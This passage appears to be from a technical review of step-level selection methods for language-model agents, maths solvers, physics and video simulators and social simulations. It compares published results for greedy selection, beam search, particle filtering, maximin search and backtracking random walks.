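After training, the model played without the checker and without selection. The table compares its success rate with that of ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final result:

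| Method | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Reward for the final result | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
| Reward for each step | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Checker playing alone | 100% | 100% | 78.6% |

The last row shows what greedy selection can achieve with these checkers if it considers every move. Some Minesweeper losses are bad luck, but guessing the least risky square is also short-sighted, since a slightly riskier one may reveal more about the rest of the board.

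Yuan and colleagues chose four candidates as a compromise. With more candidates, at least one is more likely to be an approved action, but the training trajectories also move further from those the model produces alone. In the theory of compounding errors, this mismatch is the source of drift. Suppose the model proposes an approved action 40% of the time. Alone, it would choose ten approved actions in a row about once in 10,000 attempts. Choosing from four candidates at each step raises the chance to 25%, and choosing from 16 raises it to 99.7%. With 16, the model would get little practice in the situations it will face after a mistake.

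The methods used different amounts of computation, so the table doesn't show that step rewards are more efficient. The results also depend on having a checker, which most real tasks lack. As a partial substitute, Yuan and colleagues used a stronger language model to judge actions on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. This also did better than rewarding only the final result, though such a judge can make mistakes that a puzzle solver can't.

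### Agents that can simulate before acting

An agent that can't undo its actions could still try them in a simulator first. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models this option in four tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, navigating a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban puzzles. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right. At each turn, the agent could either simulate an action or take one.

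Six of the nine models did 4 to 8 percentage points worse on average when they had the simulator. GPT-5 gained 1 point, GPT-5-mini gained 2, and one model did not change. Some models hardly used the simulator. Llama-4-Maverick used it in almost every episode and lost the most.

Episodes with more simulations were less likely to succeed, but this may be because agents simulate more when a task is difficult. However, when Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate each action before taking it, average performance fell further on every task. Some agents repeated the same actions or kept revising their plans without making progress.

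Part of the loss may come from the test's turn limit, because each simulation uses up a turn in the procedure Qian and colleagues describe. An agent that must simulate every action can therefore take only half as many real actions, which would reduce its success rate even if it interpreted every simulation correctly.

The agents also tended to use the simulator to check a single action they already favoured, whereas a lookahead search simulates several candidates and compares the results. FLARE, which does this by a fixed procedure, did improve results on ALFWorld. Qian and colleagues recommend that agents simulate several alternatives before choosing.

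Simulating one step is also more useful in some tasks than in others. On the frozen lake, it shows whether the next square is a hole, and GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89%. In Sokoban, it shows where a box will end up, but the agent still has to work out whether the puzzle remains solvable. Even on the lake, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's success rate fell from 61% to 45%, so accurate predictions alone were not enough to improve results.

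### Which tasks gained most

Raw gains make step selection look most useful for weak agents. But a strong agent has fewer failures left to fix, so it also helps to compare the share of failures that selection removed. All the results below come from greedy selection with a trained scorer:

| Agent and task | Candidates | Unaided | With selection | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, software | 4 | 22.0% | 29.2% | 9% |
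| Qwen2.5-72B, software | 4 | 22.8% | 32.4% | 12% |
| GPT-4o-mini, websites | 5 | 23.6% | 34.5% | 14% |
| GPT-4o, websites | 5 | 31.5% | 39.4% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B, information seeking | 4 | 29.5% | 38.8% | 13% |
| DeepResearch, information seeking | 4 | 62.9% | 66.8% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training, household | 16 | 64.9% | 67.9% | 9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B after three rounds, household | 16 | 88.1% | 91.0% | 24% |

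By this measure, the stronger agents did about as well as the weaker ones. Most results fall between 9% and 14%, although the tasks and scorers differed greatly. Most failures remained even with good step selection.

Gains depended more on the scorer than on the type of task. The scorers that helped were trained on the outcomes of trajectories or on comparisons between good and bad actions. Agents sometimes did worse than with no selection when the scorer was an untrained model, the agent's own confidence or a model trained only on finished trajectories. The most reliable checkers came from puzzles with fixed rules, where a program can calculate which moves keep the puzzle solvable.

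Being able to restart also helped software agents, which could add best-of-N to step selection and nearly double their success rate. Agents that can't restart have to rely on step selection, and the evidence that it helps is weakest for these agents. The success rates in the table come from containers, test websites, simulators and web research, where a failed attempt wastes little more than time and computation. They don't measure how often a scorer would stop an agent from making a mistake with real consequences, such as buying the wrong ticket.

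## Step selection in physical, video and social simulations

A simulator builds a trajectory by predicting the next state of a gas, a street or a town and using each prediction as the input for the next. An early error therefore changes every later input, as in imitation learning. Physics is a good place to study this drift because a conventional solver can compute the true trajectory in advance, which lets researchers measure the error after every step, whereas most mathematics tests check only the final answer.

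Accuracy on single steps doesn't ensure a long simulation stays close to the truth. Tong (2026), in *Learning When to Refine*, trained a neural network to simulate the Brusselator, a model of chemicals that react and spread. After training that focused on single steps, the network was moderately accurate when it started each prediction from a true state. But when it ran for 38 steps on its own output, its error was more than eight times the size of the solution. Training it on six consecutive steps of its own output, with a mild limit on extreme values, cut the error to 9% of the solution's size. Single-step accuracy also improved, so better handling of drift may not explain the whole gain.

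### Choosing the next state of a gas

*Towards Reasoning for PDE Foundation Models* (2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, applies step selection to partial differential equations (PDEs), which describe how quantities such as pressure vary in space and time. The paper uses the compressible Euler equations, which describe a gas without friction. Mass, momentum and energy can move around in the gas, but their totals stay the same. Each state is a 128 × 128 grid of densities, pressures and velocities, and a trajectory has 21 states.

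A neural simulator normally makes the same prediction every time, so there is nothing to choose between. To produce different candidates, dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, stays on after training. The algorithm then applies greedy step selection to *B* predictions of the next state. The paper describes this as "beam-search style", but the experiments don't include a true beam search, lookahead or a choice among complete simulations.

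The paper compares two kinds of scorer. One is a physical rule, such as conservation of mass:

score = −|mass after − mass before| / mass before.

The best possible score is 0, which means that the total mass hasn't changed. Similar rules cover momentum and energy.

The other scorer is a PRM. To train it, the simulator makes 100 predictions from the same state. The training procedure ranks them by mean squared error against the true next state and keeps the best, the median and the worst. The PRM then learns to score these three in the right order, with a gap of at least 0.1 between neighbours. Its training loss is

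max(0, *r*(median) − *r*(best) + 0.1) + max(0, *r*(worst) − *r*(median) + 0.1),

where *r* is the PRM's score. For example, if the PRM scores the three predictions 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30, the first term is 0.05 and the second is 0. Training therefore pushes the best and median scores further apart and leaves the worst alone. The PRM needs the true states only for training. During a simulation, it sees only the current state and the candidate.

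The table shows how much the error fell when the simulator chose among 1,000 candidates per step instead of generating one. The figures are averages over three versions of the simulator. The simulator's original training data did not include the last two types of flow, so it needed extra training on them.

| Type of flow | Physical rule | PRM |
|---|---|---|
| CRP | 6.4% | 13.9% |
| RP | 1.1% | 20.9% |
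| Gauss | −0.1% | 21.8% |
| KH | −3.1% | 2.8% |
| RM | −0.2% | 3.6% |
| RPUI | 12.1% | 20.0% |

The PRM did better in 17 of the 18 combinations of simulator and flow. The physical rule increased the error in eight of them, and the PRM increased it in one. On the four original types of flow, the paper reports that increasing *B* reduced the error with the PRM at every time step.

The percentages overstate the reduction in average error because they give every simulation equal weight. Suppose two simulations have errors of 1 and 0.01, and selection halves only the smaller one. The average percentage gain is 25%, but the average error falls by about 0.5%. The paper acknowledges that the average error improves only marginally, but argues that users care about the gain for their own starting state.

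The baseline may also be weak. The run with one candidate apparently kept dropout on, although developers normally switch it off after training because it adds random error, so part of the gain may come from removing noise that the method introduced. A comparison with the simulator with dropout off, or with the average of the 1,000 predictions, would show whether this is the case.

Selection also takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 candidates per step, a trajectory needs 20,000 predictions and 20,000 scores. The same computation could produce 1,000 complete simulations, and the results don't show whether choosing among those would work better.

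### Obeying a law and staying close to the truth

The step that best obeys a conservation law may not be the one closest to the true trajectory. A simulator that copied the current state would conserve mass, momentum and energy perfectly, so it would get the highest possible score at every step even though it predicts no change in the gas. A great many other wrong states also have the right total, because a total is a single number computed from 16,384 grid cells.

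The rule also compares each candidate with the previous predicted state, not with the true starting state. If the simulated gas loses 1% of its mass in one step, the rule then favours candidates that keep the mass at 99%.

The paper instead attributes the poor results to training data that violate conservation of mass. The reference trajectories also often fail to conserve momentum. If so, even the true next state wouldn't get the best score. Still, the rule helped noticeably on CRP and RPUI, perhaps because bad candidates there tended to gain or lose mass.

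When the PRM chose the states, conservation of mass and energy improved as *B* grew, even though the PRM's training labels measured only closeness to the true state.

The PRM has a more suitable target than the physical rule, but its labels measure only the error after one step, and errors of the same size can have very different consequences later. In the KH flows, where layers of gas slide past each other, a small disturbance at the boundary can grow into a vortex, while a similar error elsewhere may matter little. The PRM's gains were smallest on these flows, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The PRM also has no access to the true trajectory, so once the simulation has drifted, it can select a realistic continuation of the wrong state but can't identify which candidate would bring the simulation back.

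Tong directly tested the effect of a short-sighted target. In this system, one network predicts the whole next state and another proposes corrections to small patches of it. The simulator can apply only a limited number of corrections per trajectory, such as 32 over 72 frames of a shallow-water simulation, so a policy decides at each step whether to apply zero, one, two or four.

Tong trained the policy by trying each option, running the simulator to the end and measuring the error over the rest of the trajectory. Tong trained a second policy the same way, but counted only the error right after the current step.

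On the shallow-water benchmark, the far-sighted policy's error was 5.4% lower than the short-sighted policy's, but only 2.4% lower than random allocation's. The short-sighted policy therefore did about 3% worse than random. On the Brusselator, the far-sighted policy beat the short-sighted one by 2.3% and random allocation by 5.3%, so the short-sighted policy did better than random there.

These differences are small and are averages of only three training runs. The shallow-water simulation was also inaccurate under every policy, with an error of at least 69% of the solution's size. But both policies had the same simulator, available corrections and budget, so the comparison isolates the harm from ignoring later steps unusually well.

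### Video simulators without a true next frame

Video world models predict what a camera will see next, for example from a moving car. They often have no single true trajectory, because the car ahead could turn left or right. Drift is also harder to measure, since most produce only images. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 163 papers that build such models and found only six whose models let a user look up the state of objects or physical parameters during a simulation. With the other models, a user has to estimate from the pixels how far a car has moved.

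Cong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Test-Time Scaling Improve World Foundation Model?*, compared three ways of selecting driving videos generated by COSMOS, a world model with 4 billion parameters. Each step was a short group of frames. The scorer combined how similar the frames were to each other with how attractive they looked. The beam search chose which prefixes to keep at random, with higher-scoring prefixes more likely to be chosen.

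Selecting at every step would normally be slow, because turning the model's output into high-quality frames takes over two minutes. Cong and colleagues therefore scored rough versions of the frames, which took 0.015 seconds to produce. Scores for the rough and high-quality frames followed the same trend.

The table reports FVD, which measures how much a set of generated videos differs from real ones (lower is better), on two collections of driving scenes. The last column is a separate model's rating of consistency over time (higher is better).

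| Selection | FVD, nuScenes | FVD, Waymo | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 637 | 120.3 | 3.56 |
| Best-of-4 | 614 | 117.4 | 3.57 |
| Greedy, 4 candidates | 614 | 116.5 | 3.38 |
| Beam search, 4 candidates | 613 | 114.3 | 3.56 |
| Best-of-16 | 599 | 120.0 | 3.59 |
| Greedy, 16 candidates | 617 | 121.1 | 3.58 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 590 | 120.5 | 3.64 |

On nuScenes, increasing the number of candidates from four to 16 helped beam search and best-of-N but not greedy selection. On Waymo, no method with 16 candidates clearly improved on the unselected videos. Greedy selection with four candidates also lowered the consistency rating, even though consistency was part of the score it maximised. Cong and colleagues suggest that their beam search did better because the model's generation is unstable, which makes committing to one path risky.

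None of these measures shows whether the simulated traffic behaves correctly. FVD compares collections of videos, so a car that passes through another in one video would barely affect it. The similarity score has the same weakness as the conservation laws, because a frozen video would score perfectly. There is no sign that this happened, since a separate rating of movement did not fall with 16 candidates.

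In *VIGOR*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026) score videos by reconstructing the scene in three dimensions and checking whether points appear where they should in other frames. They propose using this score for both greedy and beam search. When they used it to train a video model, they added a penalty for static videos.

### Good candidates that the scorer misses

A larger pool usually contains better videos, but the scorer still has to find them. Jiang, Lu and Gao (2026), in *Sampling Headroom Is Not Selection Gain*, measured the difference on 192 scenes from Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares generated videos with films of real physical experiments. They selected complete videos, so their study tests scorers and not step selection itself. These are the results for a model with 5 billion parameters:

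| Chosen by | Pool of 4 | Pool of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 25.1 | 25.1 |
| VideoReward, trained on human preferences | 25.8 | 25.2 |
| Video model's own consistency check | 27.5 | 27.8 |
| Least motion | 30.3 | 31.9 |
| True benchmark score | 35.1 | 44.3 |

Perfect selection from the larger pool would have added 9.2 points, but the consistency check added only 0.3. In this check, the video model adds noise to a finished video, restores it and measures how much it has changed. A video can pass because it is likely under the model, whether or not its physics is right.

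On this benchmark, choosing the video with the least motion worked better than either of the more complex scorers, perhaps because the model often invented movement. But low motion isn't a general sign of quality. On a benchmark of robot videos, Jiang and colleagues' selector favours videos with enough motion.

They also derive a formula for how much a scorer improves selection. If scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, choosing the highest-scoring option achieves a fraction ρ of the gain that perfect selection would bring over a random pick. A correlation of 0.3, for example, gives 30% of that gain.

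In this model, the share of the possible gain recovered doesn't depend on the size of the pool, so a larger pool always helps if ρ is positive. Real scorers were less reliable. Choosing the video with the least motion captured 52% of the possible gain over unselected videos with four candidates, but only 35% with 16. The scores may be less informative at the extremes, which a larger pool reaches more often. Across the tests, the correlation explained about 63% of the variation in the share recovered.

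Robots can select among imagined futures in the same way. In *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026), a robot carries out the actions from the highest-scoring future at each control step.

### Extending only the part that passed

In some video tasks, a program can find the exact frame where a trajectory goes wrong. Jun, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Backtracking Search for Test-time Generative Video Reasoning*, had a video model generate videos of solutions from pictures of puzzles such as mazes. Temporal Backtracking Search (TBS) keeps the frames before an illegal move and generates a new ending, whereas best-of-N discards the whole video after one such move.

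TBS starts with a few complete videos. A verifier finds the first mistake in each and stores the prefix before it. The search then takes the stored prefix with the highest priority, usually the longest, and generates several new endings for it. It checks these the same way and repeats until it finds a solution or uses up its budget. In the maze test, it started with two videos and added two endings in each of nine rounds, for a total of 20 videos.

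The potential gain is large on long problems. In the earlier example of ten steps that each succeed half the time, 20 independent attempts include a correct solution only 2% of the time. Starting each attempt from the end of the longest correct prefix found so far raises this to 97%.

The maze results show the same pattern. Both methods solved every maze with a path of up to ten moves, but on paths of more than 40 moves, best-of-20 solved 17% and TBS solved 60%. About 73% of the failed best-of-20 attempts on hard mazes got no further than the first fifth of the path, so new attempts often failed in the same early section.

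Jun and colleagues also tested how many prefixes the search needs to remember. The greedy version kept only the best prefix after each round, and another version kept two. The table shows the share of 300 problems solved with 20 videos each:

| Puzzle | Best-of-20 | One prefix | Two prefixes | All prefixes (TBS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mazes | 60.0% | 61.0% | 78.3% | 81.0% |
| Hard sliding puzzles | 81.3% | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.7% |
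| Hard Sokoban | 78.3% | 74.7% | 77.3% | 79.7% |
| Keys and doors, longer than in training | 0.7% | 6.7% | 19.7% | 22.7% |

Most of the benefit on mazes and the long keys-and-doors problems came from keeping a second prefix. The greedy version kept only one, so it had no alternative when that prefix was hard to continue. On Sokoban, it did worse than generating complete videos independently.

Checking only the steps taken so far is also not enough in Sokoban, because a legal push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Jun and colleagues call the resulting prefixes "poisoned". When the verifier checked only for mistakes and favoured longer prefixes, TBS solved 74.2% of all Sokoban problems, compared with 82.0% for best-of-20. After they gave the verifier a search program that could recognise unsolvable positions and count the remaining moves, TBS solved 82.7% with the same video model and budget.

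The first verifier accurately judged whether moves were legal, so its main fault was its short-term target. Correcting the target improved TBS by 8.5 percentage points, but only enough to match best-of-20.

Even that result depends on tuning. Jun and colleagues chose the number of starting videos for each puzzle after comparing several settings. They used eight for the Sokoban result; with two, the best result was 76.5%. For mazes, the number made almost no difference.

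The prefix also has to include enough of the past. Jun and colleagues took 40 mazes that TBS had already solved from a stored prefix and restarted the model from only the last frame of that prefix, and it solved one. They had selected cases where the full prefix worked, so the contrast is larger than it would be on ordinary problems. But a single frame shows an object's position but not its motion, and the video model evidently needed both.

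On a navigation benchmark, Jun and colleagues used a learned, imperfect verifier. With five videos, TBS scored 0.511, compared with 0.473 for best-of-5. In a separate test, they used the true path as the verifier's reference and added errors averaging about 0.7 metres. TBS's advantage with five videos was then only 0.011, so a poor verifier removed most of the benefit but did not make TBS worse than best-of-N.

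### Plausible actions and believable societies

Social simulations have neither equations nor a single correct next step. In a typical one, language models simulate the residents of a small town, who plan their days, remember events and talk to each other. According to *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (2026), most of these systems focus on individual agents, and their behaviour over long periods is unstable and matches real collective trends poorly.

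In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations*, Gao, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether better individual decisions lead to better long-run behaviour. In 30 simulated events, each with four to eight agents, GPT-4o proposed three options whenever a human-controlled agent had to plan, act, speak or judge the importance of a memory. A person chose one or wrote a better one, which produced 57,239 pairs of preferred and rejected options.

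Gao and colleagues used the pairs to train smaller models, so the agents did not select among options during the tests. They then ran the agents through ten new events lasting three simulated days, and two language models rated the complete trajectories. With Qwen2.5-14B, the score for being in the right place rose from 1.70 to 2.41 out of 5, compared with 3.12 for human-controlled agents. Across models, most of the improvement came from imitating the preferred options, and learning from the rejected ones added little.

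The share of time the agents spent coordinating events also rose from 8% to 36%, and the share they spent taking part rose from 2% to 13%. Gao and colleagues found that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from human-controlled agents, which is zero when two distributions are identical, fell from 0.610 to 0.084.

In one event, an agent called Isabella had to host a coffee tasting. Before training, she invited nobody, another agent spread false details, and no one came. After training, she invited the agents she met, they passed the invitation along to others, and most of the participants came.

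Gao and colleagues see these results as evidence that step-level feedback need not make agents short-sighted. One reason may be that the annotators judged whether an option advanced the agent's goal, as well as whether it was feasible and fitted the situation. A scorer that rated only how natural a sentence sounded could have approved every remark in the false rumour.

The time shares are also a limited test because they don't measure order. An agent that spent the right amount of time at the café but on the wrong day would still match them perfectly. The human comparison came from annotators controlling agents in the same interface, so it doesn't show how people behave in real life.

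The data also suggest that a language model would be a poor step scorer here. GPT-4o ranked its own three options, and its first choice matched the person's choice for 39.6% of actions and 31.2% of plans, compared with about 33% expected from random choice.

Many researchers judge social simulations mainly by whether they look believable. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review in which 22 of 35 papers did so, and warns that researchers often treat evidence about single agents as evidence about the whole simulation. It can also be wrong to infer that single agents behave like people because the group does. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared simulated groups with human groups in a repeated game where players choose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off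 in both, but the agents differed from each other less than people did and responded differently to their neighbours' earlier choices.

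## Tests of remedies: better scores, softer selection and backtracking

When Yu and colleagues chose which prefixes to keep almost at random, their search retained a viable one more often than when it kept the scorer's top eight. A search can therefore sometimes improve by relying less on its existing scorer. Developers can also let the search backtrack when later steps turn out badly, or train a scorer with a more suitable target. These remedies require different amounts of resources, and they don't all fix the same fault.

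### How often noise picks a prefix that can't succeed

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* proves a minimum failure rate for greedy selection with a noisy scorer. It assumes that each score is the true value plus a limited bias and independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose one step offers *v* viable candidates and *n* that are not viable, and that without the noise, no viable candidate would outscore a non-viable one by more than Γ. Then for any number λ, greedy selection picks a non-viable prefix with a probability of at least

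Φ(λ/σ)^*v* × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^*n*],

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

The proof sets a cutoff equal to the best noise-free score of any viable candidate plus λ. The first factor is the chance that every viable candidate's noise stays below λ, which keeps all of them under the cutoff. The second is the chance that noise lifts at least one non-viable candidate above the cutoff. If both happen, a non-viable candidate has the highest score. The formula holds for every λ, so the λ that makes the product largest gives the strongest guarantee.

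A weak generator makes failure likelier through both factors, because it proposes fewer viable candidates and more non-viable ones. The table gives the failure rate with 16 candidates when every viable one is truly better than every other by exactly one standard deviation of the noise:

| Viable candidates | Minimum from the formula | Exact failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | 4% | 12% |
| 4 of 16 | 14% | 33% |
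| 1 of 16 | 49% | 74% |

A second theorem also accounts for cases where the generator produces no viable candidates. If each candidate has a 10% chance of being viable, a pool of 16 contains no viable candidate 19% of the time, and even a perfect scorer can't help.

These risks multiply over a trajectory. In the earlier example with ten steps and half of the candidates viable, greedy selection with a faithful score almost always succeeded. With the noise in the table and eight viable candidates at every step, it succeeds only about 28% of the time. Best-of-16 solves the same problem less than 2% of the time, so the theorem is not a reason to abandon step selection.

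According to the paper's abstract, the danger grows with depth, and non-viable prefixes are more likely to get high scores later in a solution. The proof instead assumes that noise stays level or shrinks as the solution progresses. In the proof, depth matters because a longer search has more chances to make a mistake it can't undo. Keeping several prefixes reduces the risk at each step, since the search then fails only if non-viable prefixes fill the beam.

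### Keeping prefixes that differ from each other

The remedy in the same paper, maximin search, targets errors that similar prefixes share. If a scorer overrates one wrong approach, it probably overrates several versions of it, and together they can fill the beam. Maximin search therefore chooses the set of *m* prefixes with the highest value of

(sum of their scores) − *B* × √(sum of their similarities).

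Similarity runs from 0 to 1. The sum counts each prefix's similarity to itself, which is 1, and counts every pair twice.

Suppose the search has to keep two of three prefixes. Two are nearly identical and score 0.90 and 0.88, while the third is completely different and scores 0.70. With *B* = 0.5, the similar pair gets 1.78 − 0.5 × √4 = 0.78. The first and third prefixes together get 1.60 − 0.5 × √2 = 0.89, so the search keeps them. With *B* = 0.2, it would keep the similar pair.

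The penalty comes from a model that assumes similar prefixes have similar PRM errors and that *B* limits the size of those errors. Under these assumptions, the penalty equals the most these errors could inflate the set's total score, so the search maximises the minimum possible true total, which gives the method its name. The method measures similarity from the PRM's internal representation of each prefix. It can't measure the errors, so it sets *B* from how much the PRM's scores vary within a trajectory.

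This rule can't improve greedy selection. When the search keeps only one prefix, every candidate gets the same penalty, so the search still picks the one with the highest score.

The paper reports that maximin search improves accuracy by 17% to 35% on average, relative to ordinary beam search with the same PRM and the same number of candidates. However, the accuracies in its main table give average relative gains of about 28%, 3%, 26% and 9% for the four combinations of two generators and two budgets. Some AIME figures in the text also disagree with the table, so the 17% to 35% range may come from another set of results.

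Most of the relative gain comes from AIME, where accuracy was so low that a few more correct answers produce a large percentage increase. In the most extreme case for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, beam search was correct on 8 of 90 attempts and maximin search on 15, a relative gain of 88%. Over all 16 comparisons, maximin search gains an average of about 2.1 percentage points over beam search and 1.4 over best-of-N.

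The results on 500 MATH problems are more reliable:

| Generator and number of candidates | Best-of-N | Beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so few of these differences are convincing alone. The pattern across all 16 comparisons is more convincing. Maximin search matched or beat best-of-N in every one, while ordinary beam search was less accurate than best-of-N in nine. With 16 candidates, maximin search added only 0.27% to the running time.

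Accuracy depends on the strength of the penalty. On 100 MATH problems, fixed values of *B* from 0.03 to 1 gave accuracies of 71%, 78%, 77% and 74%, which suggests that the search can keep too much variety as well as too little.

A further test added random noise to every score. With a standard deviation of 1, beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. On 100 problems, those losses are consistent with accuracy falling from 71% to 62% for beam search and from 74% to 73% for maximin search. The added noise was independent for each prefix, so shared errors don't explain the result. Maximin search may have lost less because noisier scores vary more within a trajectory, which raises *B* and makes the search rely less on them.

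### Drawing prefixes by chance

Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, also keep some lower-scoring prefixes, but they do it by chance. Their method, particle filtering, comes from statistics, where researchers use it to track something they can observe only through noisy measurements. With a budget of 64, it works as follows:

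1. The generator writes 64 first steps.
2. The PRM scores each prefix.
3. The search draws 64 prefixes from this set, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to exp(score). A high-scoring prefix may appear several times, while a low-scoring one may disappear.
4. The generator adds one step to each, and the process repeats until every solution is finished.

If the system stores its work on shared prefixes, this takes about as much generation as writing 64 independent solutions.

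The draw is quite even if the scores are probabilities. A prefix that scores 1 is then only 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as one that scores 0. (Puri and colleagues also mention converting scores into weights without giving a formula, so their actual draws may have been more selective.)

Even if all 64 prefixes score the same, random draws miss about 37% of them in each round, and those prefixes are dropped. After ten rounds, the surviving prefixes descend from only about 11 of the original first steps. In a test on 100 questions, several separate groups of 16 prefixes generally did better than one large group with the same total budget. These chance losses may explain why, since prefixes in one group can't displace those in another.

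Puri and colleagues compared particle filtering with best-of-N and with DVTS, which runs several beam searches side by side. These are the results on 500 MATH problems with a budget of 64:

| Generator | Single solution | Best-of-64 | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8% | 46.6% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 58.6% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0% | 82.6% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
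| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6% | 83.0% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

The gains over DVTS are large for the two Llama models, but those for the two specialised mathematics models could be due to chance. This matches the earlier finding that search helps less when the generator already succeeds often. It also helps explain why Cinquin and colleagues found no benefit from search when they used the same PRM with the strongest of these generators.

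Puri and colleagues also report that particle filtering scales 4 to 16 times faster than DVTS. To match particle filtering with a budget of 8, DVTS needed a budget of 32 with Llama-3.2-1B and 128 with Llama-3.1-8B. These budgets count solutions but not the computation used by the PRM to score them. The PRM has 7 billion parameters, so it probably used more computation than the smallest generator. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that running a reward model often adds considerable delay.

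### A random walk that can go back

Maximin search and particle filtering still can't recover a prefix once every copy is gone. VGB, an algorithm by Rohatgi and colleagues, can return to earlier prefixes. It walks at random through the tree of possible prefixes, adding or deleting one step at a time.

At each move, the walk first tosses a coin and stays where it is half of the time. Otherwise it weighs its options:

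- Deleting the last step has a weight equal to the current prefix's score.
- Adding a particular step has a weight equal to the generator's probability of writing that step, multiplied by the score of the resulting prefix.

It then picks one option with probability proportional to its weight. The walk stops after a fixed number of moves. If it ends at a complete output, it returns that output. Otherwise, it starts again.

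Suppose the current prefix scores 0.4 and the generator is equally likely to write either of two next steps, which would score 0.2 and 0.6. The weights are 0.4 for going back, 0.1 for the first step and 0.3 for the second. If the walk moves, it goes back half of the time. Now suppose both next steps would score only 0.05, which suggests that 0.4 was too high. The weight for going back is still 0.4, but the total weight for going forward is only 0.05, so 89% of the walk's moves from this prefix go back. The walk can therefore undo a step when the scores after it are low, which is what was needed with the one-step-late scorer of Example 3.2.

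This rule produces the right distribution of complete outputs even when the intermediate scores are wrong. Each prefix has a link to the shorter prefix it extends. The link's strength is the generator's probability of writing the entire longer prefix, multiplied by that prefix's score. With the weights above, the walk chooses among neighbouring links in proportion to their strength, so it spends time at each prefix in proportion to the total strength of that prefix's links.

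A complete output links only to the prefix before it, because nothing can follow it. That link's strength is the output's probability under the generator times its final score. If the final score is the true reward, the walk visits complete outputs in exactly the intended proportions. Scoring errors at unfinished prefixes don't change those proportions, but they change how long the walk spends at those prefixes and how quickly it converges. The exception is a score of zero, which removes a link and can cut off good outputs.

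### What the walk needs and how long it takes

The main guarantee requires an exact check of finished outputs and every other score to be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. The limit on the number of moves in one walk is then proportional to *H*² × (1 + ε)⁴, apart from logarithmic terms, where *H* is the number of steps in an output. If scores can be wrong by a factor of two, this limit is 16 times as high as with exact scores.

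The square arises because exact scores make going forward and going back equally likely at every unfinished prefix after the starting point. Even without the pauses, the walk takes *H*² moves on average to first reach a complete output. For 100 steps, that is 10,000 moves, compared with 100 for ordinary generation.

The walk also spends most of its time at unfinished prefixes. With exact scores, it spends only 1/(2*H*) of its time at complete outputs in the long run, or 0.5% for 100 steps. The algorithm therefore has to run the walk many times, which raises the total computation to about *H*³. Rohatgi and colleagues note that making the walk stay longer at complete outputs would reduce this to *H*². Both are far below the exponential computation that repeated sampling can require, but they are high for long trajectories.

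A second theorem doesn't require an exact final check and limits only the average error over the intended outputs. VGB then no longer produces outputs in the right proportions, but it gives most good outputs a probability that isn't too far below the intended one. Choosing the best of several runs can then give a high reward, if something can identify the best output. The theorem's bound on running time grows with the fifth power of the length.

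### Results on brackets and code

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped each walk at the first complete output. This saves time but gives up the guarantee of an exact distribution.

One task was to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket closes correctly. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on strings in which 80% of the brackets were square, then gave it an unusual beginning with only round ones. The model alone completed it correctly 2.8% of the time. They trained a scorer on 10,000 of its attempts and drew 3,000 completions with each method:

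| Method | Steps per completion | Correct | Different correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Score-weighted sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Greedy selection, 8 candidates | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Greedy selection, 32 candidates | 544 | 92.6% | 1 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

For someone who needs one valid string, greedy selection with eight candidates used less computation than VGB and was more accurate. VGB's advantage is that its completions are more varied. With 32 candidates, greedy selection's correct completions were all identical, and its accuracy fell by five points.

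Compared with score-weighted sampling, VGB kept the variety and raised accuracy from 58% to 93%, but took 23 times as many steps. A program can easily check brackets, so a developer could instead use those steps to sample 23 strings, at least one of which would almost always be valid.

The version with momentum tends to keep moving in its current direction, which avoids much of the drifting back and forth. It looks like the best compromise in this table, but it was no better than score-weighted sampling in a test of how closely the outputs matched the intended distribution.

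That second test used 12 unusual beginnings and an exact check of the finished strings. Rohatgi and colleagues compared where the opening brackets fell in each method's output with where they should fall. VGB had a lower error than score-weighted sampling for every beginning, averaging 0.25 against 0.39. It took an average of 416 steps per completion, compared with 604 for writing whole strings until one was valid. That simpler method gives exactly the right distribution, so backtracking saved about a third of the steps but left some error.

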